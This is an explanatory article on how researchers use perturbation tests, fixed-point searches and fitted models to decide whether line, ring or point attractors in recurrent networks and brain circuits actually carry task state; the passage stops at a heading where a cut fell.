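# Perturbation tests for functional attractors in neural networks

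## What is an attractor, and when does it carry a task's state?

An attractor is a set of states that a changing system moves towards from nearby and then stays in. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning use the idea to explain how a brain circuit or an artificial neural network can retain information, such as the direction an animal is facing or the balance of praise and blame in a review, after the input that supplied it has gone. An attractor is *functional* if the system uses the state it keeps there, so that changing the state changes later behaviour in the way the attractor account predicts. In a perturbation test, researchers deliberately change the state and observe what follows. These tests matter because fixed points, lines and rings also appear in networks and recordings for other reasons.

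### States, update rules and fixed points

The *state* of a network is the vector of all its unit activations at one moment. For a network of n units that vector is a point in an n-dimensional *state space*, and the running network traces a trajectory through it. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural model families, give the condition that a state has to meet: together with the present input, it must determine what happens next, with no further appeal to the past. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), which feeds its own activations back into itself at every step, the *update rule* F does the determining:

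h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here h_t is the state after step t, and x_t is the input at that step, such as one word of a review. A *readout*, often a weighted sum of the activations, turns the state into an output. An ordinary feedforward network maps input to output in one pass and carries no state from one evaluation to the next, so it has no attractors in this sense.

When the input is constant, a *fixed point* is a state h* that the update rule maps to itself, F(h*, x) = h*. For example, take a single unit with no input that follows the rule h_t = λh_{t−1}. Zero is a fixed point for every value of λ. If λ = 0.5, any displacement from zero halves at each step, so the fixed point is stable. If λ = 1.1, displacements grow by 10% at each step, so it is unstable. If λ = 1, every state is a fixed point, and the unit keeps whatever value the last input left in it. In a larger network, a fixed point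 can also be a *saddle*, which is stable in some directions and unstable in others. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting states that end in it.

Milnor (1985) remarked in *On the Concept of Attractor* that mathematicians did not agree on the most useful definition of "attractor", and the term is still used loosely in some work on neural networks. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, count a fixed point as an attractor if its basin contains anything besides the point itself. By that definition a saddle would count, since some states approach it along its stable directions. Perturbation experiments need a stricter definition, in which nearby states return from every direction.

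### Points, lines and rings

Separate point attractors suit a choice among a few items. In a Hopfield network, the classic model of this type, learning strengthens the connections between units that are active together until each stored pattern becomes a stable fixed point. A corrupted pattern usually lies in the basin of the original, so running the network restores the original. Separate point attractors are poor at storing a continuous quantity, because all states in a basin converge to the same point.

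Storing a continuous quantity requires a *continuous attractor*, a connected set of fixed points. On a line attractor, the state stays where the last input left it, while displacements off the line decay. The attractor is the line as a whole, since no single point on it attracts its neighbours on the line. A ring attractor works the same way for a variable that wraps around, such as compass heading.

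Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, describe how a circuit can form a line or ring attractor. For a line, near-linear neurons feed activity back along one direction with just enough strength to cancel its natural decay. For a ring, neighbouring neurons excite each other and inhibit the rest, which produces a bump of activity. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring because the connections follow the same pattern at every position. Small errors disrupt both constructions. If the feedback is slightly too weak, activity along the line decays, and if the ring's connections are uneven, it breaks up into separate point attractors. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) therefore treats both discrete and continuous attractor networks as idealised models, with real circuits probably somewhere in between. A common approximation is the *slow manifold*, an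 attracting surface on which the state drifts slowly instead of standing still.

### Searching a trained network for fixed points

Anyone who has the update rule of a trained network can look for its fixed points directly. Letting the network run until it settles finds many of the stable ones but misses the saddles. The method that much later work follows comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. Its core is a single number for each state, written here for a network that runs in discrete steps:

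q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

The quantity q(h) is half the squared length of the step the network would take from h, so it is zero only at fixed points. The researcher runs the network on its task, picks hundreds or thousands of the states it visits, and starts a numerical minimiser of q from each. Starting there keeps the search near the part of state space the task uses, though the minimiser may still end up elsewhere.

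The researcher also has to choose the input x. Sussillo and Barak set it to zero for memory tasks with brief input pulses. For a network that produced sine waves at a frequency set by a constant input, they left that input on. The fixed points they analysed, one for each of 51 frequencies, do not exist without it.

Each solution needs a stability check. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of local derivatives of the update rule, and near a fixed point a small displacement δ becomes roughly Jδ one step later. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by its eigenvalue λ. The displacement shrinks if the magnitude of λ is below 1, grows if it is above 1 and persists if it equals 1. In continuous-time models, where F gives a velocity instead of a next state, the threshold is instead a real part of zero. The time constant in steps is τ = |1/ln|λ||, so λ = 0.5 gives a memory of about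 1.4 steps, 0.99 about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. A line attractor should have one eigenvalue at 1, with its eigenvector pointing along the line, and all other eigenvalues should have magnitudes well below 1.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies the linear approximation by the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a *hyperbolic* fixed point, which is one with no eigenvalue exactly on the boundary between decay and growth. A point on a perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue on that boundary, so the theorem does not cover it, and researchers have to check the approximation against the network itself.

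Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a network of 1,000 units that they had trained as a 3-bit flip-flop, in which each of three outputs holds +1 or −1 according to the last pulse on its own input. From 600 starting states they obtained 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and these appeared to mediate the switches between memories. To test this on one switch, they raised the amplitude of the relevant input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. The trajectories passed closer and closer to the saddle until the state switched to the other memory. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and, in their words, "no obvious utility", so the search can also find fixed points that the network does not appear to use for the task.

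### A small q is only a slow point

Numerical minimisation never returns an exact zero, so every study needs a cut-off, and a state that passes it is a *slow point*. It may or may not have a true fixed point nearby. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable system that makes the difference exact:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

A fixed point requires (x₁ − ½)² = −a, which has no solution when a is above zero. Yet q still has a local minimum at x₁ = ½, the "ghost" of the vanished fixed points, and trajectories slow down as they funnel past it. At the ghost, q is a²/4. For a = 0.0001 that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, below the cut-off of 10⁻⁸ that *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) applies to networks that classify user requests. A search using that cut-off would report an approximate fixed point, although the system has no fixed points.

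Published cut-offs for q differ by many orders of magnitude. *JEDI* (2026), which infers dynamics from neural recordings, used 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹ for motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranked about 1,000 slow points per memory period and computed eigenvalues for the 100 slowest. Definitions of q also differ, and some divide by the number of units instead of by two. With that definition, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ in a network of 100 units allows steps of length 0.001, and a thousand such steps in one direction move the state a distance of 1.

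Slow points can still be useful. Few tasks need unlimited memory, as Sussillo and Barak point out, and under noise a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one. But *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) states that its "fixed points" include approximate ones, and readers should assume the same of papers that don't specify.

### Counting words along a line

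In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real language task. They trained four kinds of RNN to label texts as positive or negative, using film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their worked example is an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a gated RNN, and it was a standard text model at the time.

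Two or three principal components (the directions in which the recorded states vary most) captured about 90% of the variance in the LSTM's activity. As the LSTM read a review, words like "amazing" moved the state one way along the main axis and words like "horrible" moved it the other way, while neutral words hardly moved it. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a one-dimensional curve, and other cut-offs gave similar results. The curve ran in the direction of the readout weights. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

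The eigenvalues fitted the same account. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, the next two around 100, and the rest decayed faster; an average Yelp review has about 175 words. If ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors of the slowest mode and J_inp is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the input, a word x contributes roughly

r λᵏ (ℓ · J_inp x)

to the state k words later. The bracket is a single number: how far this word pushes. It was positive for favourable words, negative for unfavourable ones and near zero for neutral ones. The vector r gives the direction of the push, which lay along the curve. With λ close to 1 the push barely fades, so the state's position on the line amounts to a running count of good words minus bad ones.

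A count seems to explain much of the networks' behaviour. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up word weights and ignores order, reached 93.37% on Yelp against 95.05% for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all four RNNs. The linear description had an error of about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the real one. The description is therefore good locally at each fixed point, but the account of how the network's state moves along the line over a whole review is partly an extrapolation. A plain RNN on Yelp was an exception to the pattern, with an unstable oscillation.

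### Five claims inside "functional attractor"

To call that line a functional attractor is to make five claims at once, and each of them can be false while others are true:

- (a) The structure exists in the system, and not only in the plot.
- (b) The system's own dynamics maintain it.
- (c) The trajectories of the task reach it.
- (d) Its state encodes the task variable.
- (e) Later computation uses that state.

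A plot of recorded activity shows the *activity manifold*, the low-dimensional surface near which the observed states lie, whatever produces it. Fixed-point finding does more to establish (a) because it analyzes the update rule rather than the recordings. This advantage is smaller for brains, because their update rule is unknown. *JEDI* fits a model to the recordings and searches that model for fixed points, after a qualitative check of the method on an artificial network whose true fixed points can be computed. Even so, a fixed point in the fitted model has to be inferred to exist in the cortex.

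The evidence for (b) is the eigenvalues, together with runs in which the input is constant or absent. A brain circuit always receives input from somewhere, so Khona and Fiete ask for *effectively autonomous* dynamics, meaning that over the period in question inputs must be steady and must not favour some of the candidate states over others. If an input favours one state, the circuit's activity can be just as steady even though the memory is stored upstream. The sentiment networks have a milder version of this problem because they receive a new word at every step of a review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues addressed it by repeating the linearisation around the average word instead of zero input, and got the same results.

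Claim (c) can fail even in a network with many attractors, because the network may end in the same one for every sequence in its data. Lambrechts and colleagues call an attractor *reachable* if some input sequence leaves the state inside its basin. In their experiments, networks learned long-memory tasks only as the number of reachable attractors rose. This correlation is consistent with attractors acting as storage, but it does not establish what any particular attractor stores.

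Decoding bears on (d). Researchers train a simple classifier or regression model to predict the task variable from the state. If it succeeds, the state contains information about that variable.

Neither method can establish (e), as a small example shows. Suppose a network's state has two parts, u and v. u does the task, while v follows v_t = v_{t−1} + c · x_t, adding up the evidence word by word, but v sends nothing to u or the readout. With no input, any value of v combined with a fixed point of u is a fixed point of the whole network, so the search returns a perfect line of fixed points with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Every review moves the state along that line, and a decoder recovers the running total without error. Yet deleting v changes none of the network's predictions. Khona and Fiete's signatures of an attractor in a real system are that states gather on a low-dimensional subset,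 return to it after a perturbation, and stay there for a long time without outside drive. These signatures would not reveal that v is unused either, because they test for an attractor, and v has one.

The case for the sentiment line is stronger than the case for v, because the line runs along the readout weights. The prediction is a weighted sum of the final state, so shifting that state along the line must shift the prediction. The alignment doesn't show whether the position on the line halfway through a review carries the first half's evidence to the end, or whether other slow modes carry much of it. The linearised network went wrong over that stretch.

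A year later, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) ran an experiment that does address (e), for a different part of the same kind of network. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* examines how a gated RNN handles phrases like "not bad" or "extremely good", which a plain count of positive and negative words gets wrong. They found that words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line for some 5 to 10 steps and change the effect of the words that follow. The push is in directions that the plot of the top two principal components did not show. When they deleted the state's component in those directions at every step, accuracy fell by roughly 4%, about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review, but the network still added up plain positive and negative words. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.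 Neither paper reports moving the state from one place on the line to another mid-review and following the prediction from there, which would test the count directly.

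## How can an attractor appear where none does the work?

The idle accumulator v in the previous section was a real attractor that its network never used. In other cases the circuit has no such attractor, and the line or ring comes from the analysis method, an input, or a model fitted to the recordings.

### Waves and loops from smooth noise

Plots from principal component analysis usually show the state's path along the first two or three components. If activity is smooth in time, these plots contain waves and loops even when the neurons carry only noise. Shinn (2023) named these patterns phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) argue that the problem arises because such methods optimise specific statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

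Principal component analysis can produce waves from many independent noise signals with the same smoothness, even if no individual signal oscillates. With enough signals, the time course of each principal component is an eigenvector of C(t, s), the matrix of covariances between activity at times t and s. For steady noise, C depends only on the gap between t and s. If time also wrapped around, so that the last moment adjoined the first, the eigenvectors would be exact sines and cosines, in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and plotting one member of a pair against the other would give a circle. A real recording has a beginning and an end, so the waves are only approximate, but the slowest ones still come first because smooth noise has most of its variance at low frequencies.

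A random walk has no preferred direction, and nothing pulls its state back to a curve, yet it can look as if it follows one. Suppose that very many units each take independent random steps, and the analyst subtracts each unit's average over a recording of length T. The k-th principal component then follows cos(πkt/T) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two capture about 76%, which looks like low-dimensional structure. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, so the state seems to travel along a smooth curve.

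Small differences in timing have a similar effect. Suppose that every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i does so with a small time shift τᵢ, as can happen when researchers pool neurons from different sessions. Then

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The second term of the expansion adds a component shaped like the signal's first derivative, and the third adds one shaped like its second derivative, so a one-dimensional response appears to have several dimensions. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this derivation to explain its own results from a working-memory task, where the second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated neurons whose bell-shaped responses differed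 only by random offsets, and the first two components traced a horseshoe shape.

Not every loop is an artifact, however. The reaching study compared the rotation in its recordings with the rotation in shuffled data, including shuffled data with a matched covariance, and concluded in favor of a dynamical system. A plotted loop or line needs this kind of control, in which the same analysis is run on surrogate data that are as smooth as the recordings but lack the proposed dynamics.

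### Memory that sits in the input

A steady input can hold a state in place. With a constant input u, the one-unit rule with λ = 0.5 becomes h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + u, and the unit settles at 2u. If u differs between trials, the resting states from those trials form a line. But when the input stops, the unit's value halves at every step.

Fluctuating inputs are harder to catch. Let the input have a memory of its own, u_t = μu_{t−1} + noise, and let the circuit follow h_t = λh_{t−1} + u_t. Combining the two rules gives

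h_t = (λ + μ)h_{t−1} − λμh_{t−2} + noise

Swapping λ and μ leaves this equation unchanged. A fast circuit with a slow input therefore produces the same statistics as a slow circuit with a fast input, and the two cannot be distinguished from recordings of h alone, however long. Regressing h_t on h_{t−1} gives a coefficient of (λ + μ)/(1 + λμ). For λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, the coefficient is 0.9655, which corresponds to a memory of 28.5 steps, although the circuit's own memory is 1.4 steps and the input's is about 9.5.

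Crosser and Brinkman (2025), in *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, studied this ambiguity in a simulated network of spiking neurons on a 25 × 25 × 25 lattice. They could tune both the network and its input close to a critical point, where fluctuations die away very slowly. When either was near that point, the covariance of the spikes had a long tail. They then raised or lowered the membrane potential of every neuron at once and averaged the return to baseline over 400 trials. The return had a long tail only if the network itself was near its critical point. Averaging over trials removes the input's fluctuations because they are unrelated to the timing of the push.

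The drawback is the experimental time required. Crosser and Brinkman needed only 10 trials for the covariances, but a network close to its critical point takes a long time to settle after each push. Their input network also had the same simple wiring as the spiking network, which no real sensory pathway would have.

### Large components and the output

The components with the most variance may have little direct effect on the output. If the readout is z = w · x, with output weights w, the overall size of the output over a trial is

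‖z‖ = ρ‖w‖‖x‖

where ρ measures the correlation between the output weights and the states. The task fixes the size of the output. Training with noise keeps the size of the activity in a similar range across networks, so ρ and the size of the weights have to compensate for each other. With small output weights, ρ must be large, and the largest components of activity point along the readout. This is the *aligned* regime. With large output weights, ρ must be small, and the network is in the *oblique* regime, where the largest components are nearly orthogonal to the readout. The size of the output weights before training is enough to select the regime, and it did so across five standard neuroscience tasks.

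The difference between aligned and oblique networks is easiest to see in networks that learn to produce a signal rotating clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on an initial pulse. In an aligned network, the two largest components reproduce the output well, and the trajectories for the two directions rotate in opposite senses, as the output does. In an oblique network, the output is just as correct, but both trajectories rotate in the same sense in the plane of the two largest components. Five dimensions capture 90% of that network's variance, but reconstructing its output with R² above 0.9 takes eight. A plot of only the top two components would show two similar cycles and miss the difference that the task depends on.

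The networks do use the cycle, though. Pushing the state along the two largest components causes a lasting phase shift in the output of both networks. In the oblique network, pushing the state along the output weights causes a larger immediate jump but a smaller lasting effect. The large components keep the rhythm going, and smaller components carry it to the output. When a cycle aligns poorly with the readout, a perturbation test is therefore still needed to tell whether the output depends on it.

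Findings also generalise less well from oblique networks than from aligned ones. On the rotation task, aligned networks with different random starting weights developed very similar dynamics, while oblique networks developed visibly different ones. An attractor in a single oblique network may therefore reveal little about how other networks, or brains, solve the same task. The extent of the problem depends on the task, since on the flip-flop task the oblique networks were noisier but their dynamics had no obvious qualitative differences.

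### Attractors that the fitted model adds

Researchers who search a fitted model for a brain circuit's attractors usually have recordings from only a small fraction of its neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, examined the consequences with simulated circuits whose mechanism they knew. Two of their circuits add up an incoming signal u over time, and both follow

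τż = −z + Jz + bu

where z is the activity, J the recurrent weights and b the input weights. The first is a line attractor, with a symmetric J that has one eigenvalue equal to 1. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next and none excites itself. All eigenvalues of its J are zero. The chain remembers only because a signal takes time to travel along it, so its memory lasts for a time proportional to its length.

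Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recordings very well, and each had a single slow direction. Earlier work on the mouse hypothalamus had introduced a "line attractor score", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and took scores above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, even though the chain has no such mode.

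Qian and colleagues attribute the error to the limits of a small model. With five dimensions and a fixed time constant per unit, it can't represent a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue. The ambiguity about inputs also applies here, because unrecorded neurons act as an unseen input to the recorded ones. For example, if unit A feeds unit B, both have λ = 0.5, and only A receives noise, then regressing B on its own previous value gives a coefficient of 0.8. That coefficient implies a memory of 4.5 steps, although each unit's own memory is only 1.4 steps.

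Symmetric circuits are safe, and the algebra shows why. For a long recording of a linear circuit driven by white noise, and with negligible regularisation, the fitted weights are

Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ)⁻¹

where B holds the circuit's true weights, S is the covariance of its activity and P selects the recorded neurons. If B is symmetric, S equals c(I − B)⁻¹ for some constant c, and the formula reduces to Â = I − c(PSPᵀ)⁻¹. The covariance of a subset of neurons cannot have a larger eigenvalue than the covariance of all of them. So no mode in the fit can outlast the slowest mode in the circuit. Without symmetry this guarantee is gone, and an experimenter seldom knows whether the circuit is symmetric. In nonlinear networks with low-rank connectivity (feedback through only a few directions), Qian and colleagues found that the fits could also gain extra stable fixed points and limit cycles, which are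 closed loops that sustain themselves.

The mathematical form of the fitted model can also add features that the real dynamics lack. A *recurrent switching linear dynamical system* divides state space into regions and gives each region its own linear rule. Near a border, the fitted model may flip back and forth between two rules, so it oscillates where the real dynamics change smoothly. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, blended the rules across the borders and also estimated the uncertainty in the dynamics at each point. They compared models on simulated recordings from two systems that rotate in opposite directions and merge smoothly. Their model's fixed points were close to the true ones, and closer than the switching model's. A more flexible Gaussian-process model produced an extra fixed point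 in a region that the true states never visited, so fixed points far from the data deserve little trust.

Hu and colleagues then reanalysed a recording from the hypothalamus work, in which an earlier switching model had found an approximate line attractor for an aggressive state. The recording covered 104 neurons in one mouse for about 343 seconds, during encounters with two intruders. The new model found a band of probable slow points in the same place, so the line is unlikely to be an artifact of hard borders. This result is weaker evidence against the objection from partial observation, because both models used the same 104 neurons, and a chain running through unrecorded cells could produce the same false result in both. The probabilities in the new model express uncertainty within that model, and Hu and colleagues warn that their fitting method tends to understate it. Researchers have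 since stimulated this circuit directly, which is a stronger test of the objection.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish, so the whole circuit is available for comparison. In this circuit, one population of neurons, lPT, depends on structured input from another, ePT. An automated search for models without structural constraints found one that largely missed this input and relied on feedback within lPT instead. When the fitted model was pushed into a saturated state, it oscillated on the way back and decayed at the wrong rates, which exposed the error. A second model was given a list of which ePT-to-lPT connections existed, but not their strengths. It recovered the sign and the pattern of strengths of those connections and closely followed the true relaxation.

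Correctly inferring hidden variables does not establish which mechanism a network uses either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of the classic equations for a nerve impulse and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "State Recovery Does Not Certify Mechanism".

### How far recordings alone can go

Repeated trials of the same condition never produce identical activity. Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, treat this variability as a supply of small natural perturbations. The *residual* δ_t is the difference between the state on one trial at time t and the average state at that time over all trials of the condition. They fit

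δ_{t+1} = A_t δ_t + noise

separately for each time and condition. Subtracting the average removes any input that is the same on every trial. What remains shows whether small deviations shrink, persist or grow near the average path, and under the right conditions the eigenvalues of A_t can be read like those of a Jacobian.

In simulations, residual dynamics distinguished mechanisms that average activity could not. Galgali and colleagues built decision models around a saddle, a line attractor and a point attractor, and chose inputs that made the models' overall flows, which combine recurrent dynamics and input, look similar. The cosine similarity between these flows (1 means identical directions) was between 0.94 and 0.99 for every pair of models. For the residual dynamics, it was 0.58 between the line and point attractors, 0.27 between the saddle and line attractor, and 0.02 between the saddle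 and point attractor.

In an ordinary regression, measurement noise in δ_t makes deviations seem to fade faster than they do. The method therefore first predicts δ_t from earlier moments, which removes much of the noise, and then regresses δ_{t+1} on that prediction. In simulations, the second-stage estimates matched the true eigenvalues, while ordinary regression consistently gave values that were too small.

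Galgali and colleagues applied this to the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that judged the direction of a moving stimulus and answered with an eye movement. The residual dynamics changed during a trial but were consistently stable. This is hard to reconcile with a saddle in this area making the decision, because a saddle should amplify small deviations. The analysis also suggests that inputs from upstream areas drive the strong rotation of the average trajectories around the time of the eye movement.

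The residual analysis assumes that trial-to-trial differences in the input are uncorrelated over time. If they are correlated, the residuals pick up those correlations, as h did in the two-rule example above. In simulations by Galgali and colleagues, a correlated input made deviations in the recorded area seem to last longer than the area's own dynamics allowed, and it made a stable area look unstable just after the input began. An upstream area that rotated could also make a non-rotating area seem to rotate. Swapping the dynamics of the two areas did not change the result.

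This bias generally makes memory look longer, so the method gives better evidence against an attractor than for one. An eigenvalue near 1 could come from a line attractor or from a slow input. Rapid decay is more reliable evidence, provided that the natural fluctuations are large enough to estimate well. When they are too small, the estimates are biased whatever the width of the time bins. The method also can't locate attractors. Residuals are zero on the average path by definition, so the fixed point of the residual dynamics always lies on that path, wherever the circuit's own fixed points are. Finding the circuit's fixed points would require knowing the input.

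### Building interventions into the model

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, add deliberate stimulation to both the data and the fitted model. The latent state x follows

x_{t+1} = m_t ⊙ g(x_t) + Bu_t + ε_t

Here g is a learned nonlinear update rule, B maps the stimulation u_t onto latent variables, and ε_t is noise. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m_t is 0 for every latent variable that the stimulation targets at time t and 1 for the rest. The new value of a targeted variable therefore depends on the stimulation and the noise but not on the past. A second learned function, f, maps the latent state to the recorded signals.

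The identifiability proof first shows that, even without interventions, two models that give the same distribution of noise-free signals can differ only by an affine map, x̂ = Mx + c with M invertible. Interventions then restrict M. If, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention targets exactly one of them, the two models can differ only in the order, scale and zero point of their variables.

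The first stage matters more than the second for attractors, because an affine change of coordinates moves fixed points but neither creates nor destroys them, and it preserves the eigenvalues. In principle, passive recordings could therefore distinguish a line attractor from a point attractor, but the theorem guarantees this only under certain conditions. The function f must be injective, meaning that the noise-free signals determine the entire latent state. Recording 5% of a long chain violates this condition, so the theorem does not rule out the mismatch that Qian and colleagues found. The true dynamics must also belong to the model class, with Gaussian noise of constant covariance. Finally, the theorem assumes that the complete distributions are known, but real recordings constrain the dynamics only where the state has been.

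This last condition mattered in simulations by Tolle and colleagues. They generated data from a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable wells, using 40 trials of 20 seconds each. A linear version of the model recovered the first two systems but merged the two wells into a single fixed point. The nonlinear version recovered all three flow fields in its best runs, and over 10 runs it tracked the latent state of the two-well system significantly better than the linear version did.

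They then varied the stimulation for the two-well system. As the number of interventions rose from zero to about 600, the accuracy of the recovered latent trajectories rose from near chance to near its maximum. Without stimulation, the state rarely crosses from one well to the other, so the data contain little information about the region between them. For the same number of pulses, varying their size helped most (Cohen's d = 1.86, the difference in means in units of standard deviation), and irregular timing also helped (d = 0.71). Pulses of one size at regular intervals did worst. This is a problem because typical stimulation datasets, as Tolle and colleagues describe them, have few channels, fixed amplitudes and regular timing.

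In the same simulations, reconstruction accuracy, a common measure of success, stayed near its ceiling even when the model had failed to recover the latent dynamics. This measure tests how well the model reproduces a recording it has been given in full. Rollout accuracy, which tests how well the model predicts everything that follows when given only a starting state, was a better guide. A close match between a fitted model and its recordings is therefore weak evidence for any attractor inside the model.

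Real data have no true latent states to compare with, so the method is judged by its predictions. On prefrontal recordings from one macaque, with 686 control and 685 stimulation trials, the nonlinear model's advantage in rollout accuracy over the linear one was largest on the stimulation trials. In one epilepsy patient, it predicted responses at a stimulation site absent from training with a correlation of 0.71, against 0.37 for the linear model. However, that site was only 3.5 mm from the nearest trained one, and the theorem does not cover unseen sites. It is also unclear whether an electrical pulse cuts a population off from its own past as cleanly as the mask assumes, though the method was partly robust to softer interventions in simulations. Both datasets suggest that a linear model misses dynamics that matter for the response to stimulation, but neither identifies an attractor.

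### Predicting interventions the model has never seen

Tolle and colleagues included stimulation trials in training. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025) instead fitted recurrent networks to electrophysiological recordings and tested them on optogenetic perturbations that were not in the training data. These perturbations use light to activate or silence chosen neurons. Generic RNNs, the most common type in the field, predicted the effects poorly.

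Sourmpis and colleagues also built networks with spiking units and a structured arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some of these biological constraints, but not all, improved the predictions, both in a simulated dataset and in recordings from live mice. As with the zebrafish model, knowing about the wiring helped when activity alone was consistent with too many mechanisms.

The test is demanding because a fitted network with an artificial attractor should hold or restore a displaced state when the real circuit does neither. Passing the test supports the fitted dynamics, at least for the kinds of perturbation tested, but does not show whether the animal uses the state. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would address that question more directly. In simulations, the gradients of a fitted network, which estimate how a tiny change in each neuron's activity alters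 the outcome, predicted the effects of very small perturbations in the recorded circuit. Experimenters could use such gradients to choose which neurons to stimulate in order to bias an animal's behaviour.

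## What do pushes off and along the manifold test?

A researcher can use a perturbation test to check whether a circuit holds its own state in place and whether later computation uses that state. The answers depend on the direction of the push.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, distinguish two kinds of perturbation. An *on-manifold perturbation* moves the state along the activity manifold to another state that the system normally visits. An *off-manifold perturbation* moves the state away from the manifold. These definitions don't depend on the dynamics, so testing for an attractor requires observing how the state moves after the perturbation.

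### Predictions for continuous and discrete attractors

The definition of a continuous attractor implies that a push off the manifold should decay, while a push along it should persist after the stimulation ends. If the attractor is functional, the push along the manifold should also shift the output by the normal difference between the outputs of the states before and after the push.

A network at a discrete attractor returns to it after a small push but can move to a different attractor after a large one. The simplest system in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) is ẋ = x − x³, which has stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. A push of 0.9 moves the state from −1 to −0.1, and it then returns to −1. A push of 1.1 moves it from −1 to 0.1, and it then continues to 1. The lasting change is 0 in the first case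 and 2 in the second, and no push leads to a stable state in between.

A plot of lasting displacement against the size of an on-manifold push can distinguish several kinds of attractor. The plot is a straight line of slope 1 for a continuous attractor, a step for two point attractors, and zero throughout for a single point attractor. A line attractor that has broken up into closely spaced point attractors gives a staircase, which is easy to mistake for the straight line unless some pushes are smaller than the steps. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) most often found a ring of such point attractors in networks they trained to remember an angle. If a ring had eight evenly spaced stable angles with boundaries halfway between them, a push from one of those angles would need to exceed 22.5° to have a lasting effect.

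### A line attractor with two units

Ságodi and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand:

ẋ = −x + [Wx + b]₊, with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and b = [1; 1]

The subscript + means that negative values become zero. Each unit decays, receives a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other unit. While both activities are below 1, the two equations have the same right-hand side:

ẋ₁ = ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁ − x₂

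Every state on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore a fixed point. Both activities change at the same rate, so their difference x₁ − x₂ stays constant, and the distance of their sum from 1 shrinks as e^(−2t). The Jacobian has eigenvalue 0 along the line and −2 across it.

Suppose the network rests at (0.7, 0.3) and the readout is x₁ − x₂, so the output is 0.4. A push of (0.1, 0.1) moves the state straight off the line to (0.8, 0.4). After one unit of time, only 14% of that displacement remains, and the state settles back at (0.7, 0.3). The output stays at 0.4 throughout because x₁ and x₂ change by equal amounts. A push of (0.1, −0.1) moves the state along the line to (0.8, 0.2), where it stays, so the output remains at 0.6.

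Most real pushes mix the two directions. Raising only the first unit by 0.2 moves the state to (0.9, 0.3). Half of that push lies along the line and half across it, so the state settles at (0.8, 0.2). The second unit ends up 0.1 lower, although only the first was stimulated. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* uses this kind of interaction to distinguish attractor networks from models in which each neuron keeps its own value. The connections in an attractor network restore the relationships between pushed and unpushed cells, while in a model with independent neurons those relationships stay altered.

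### Two impostors

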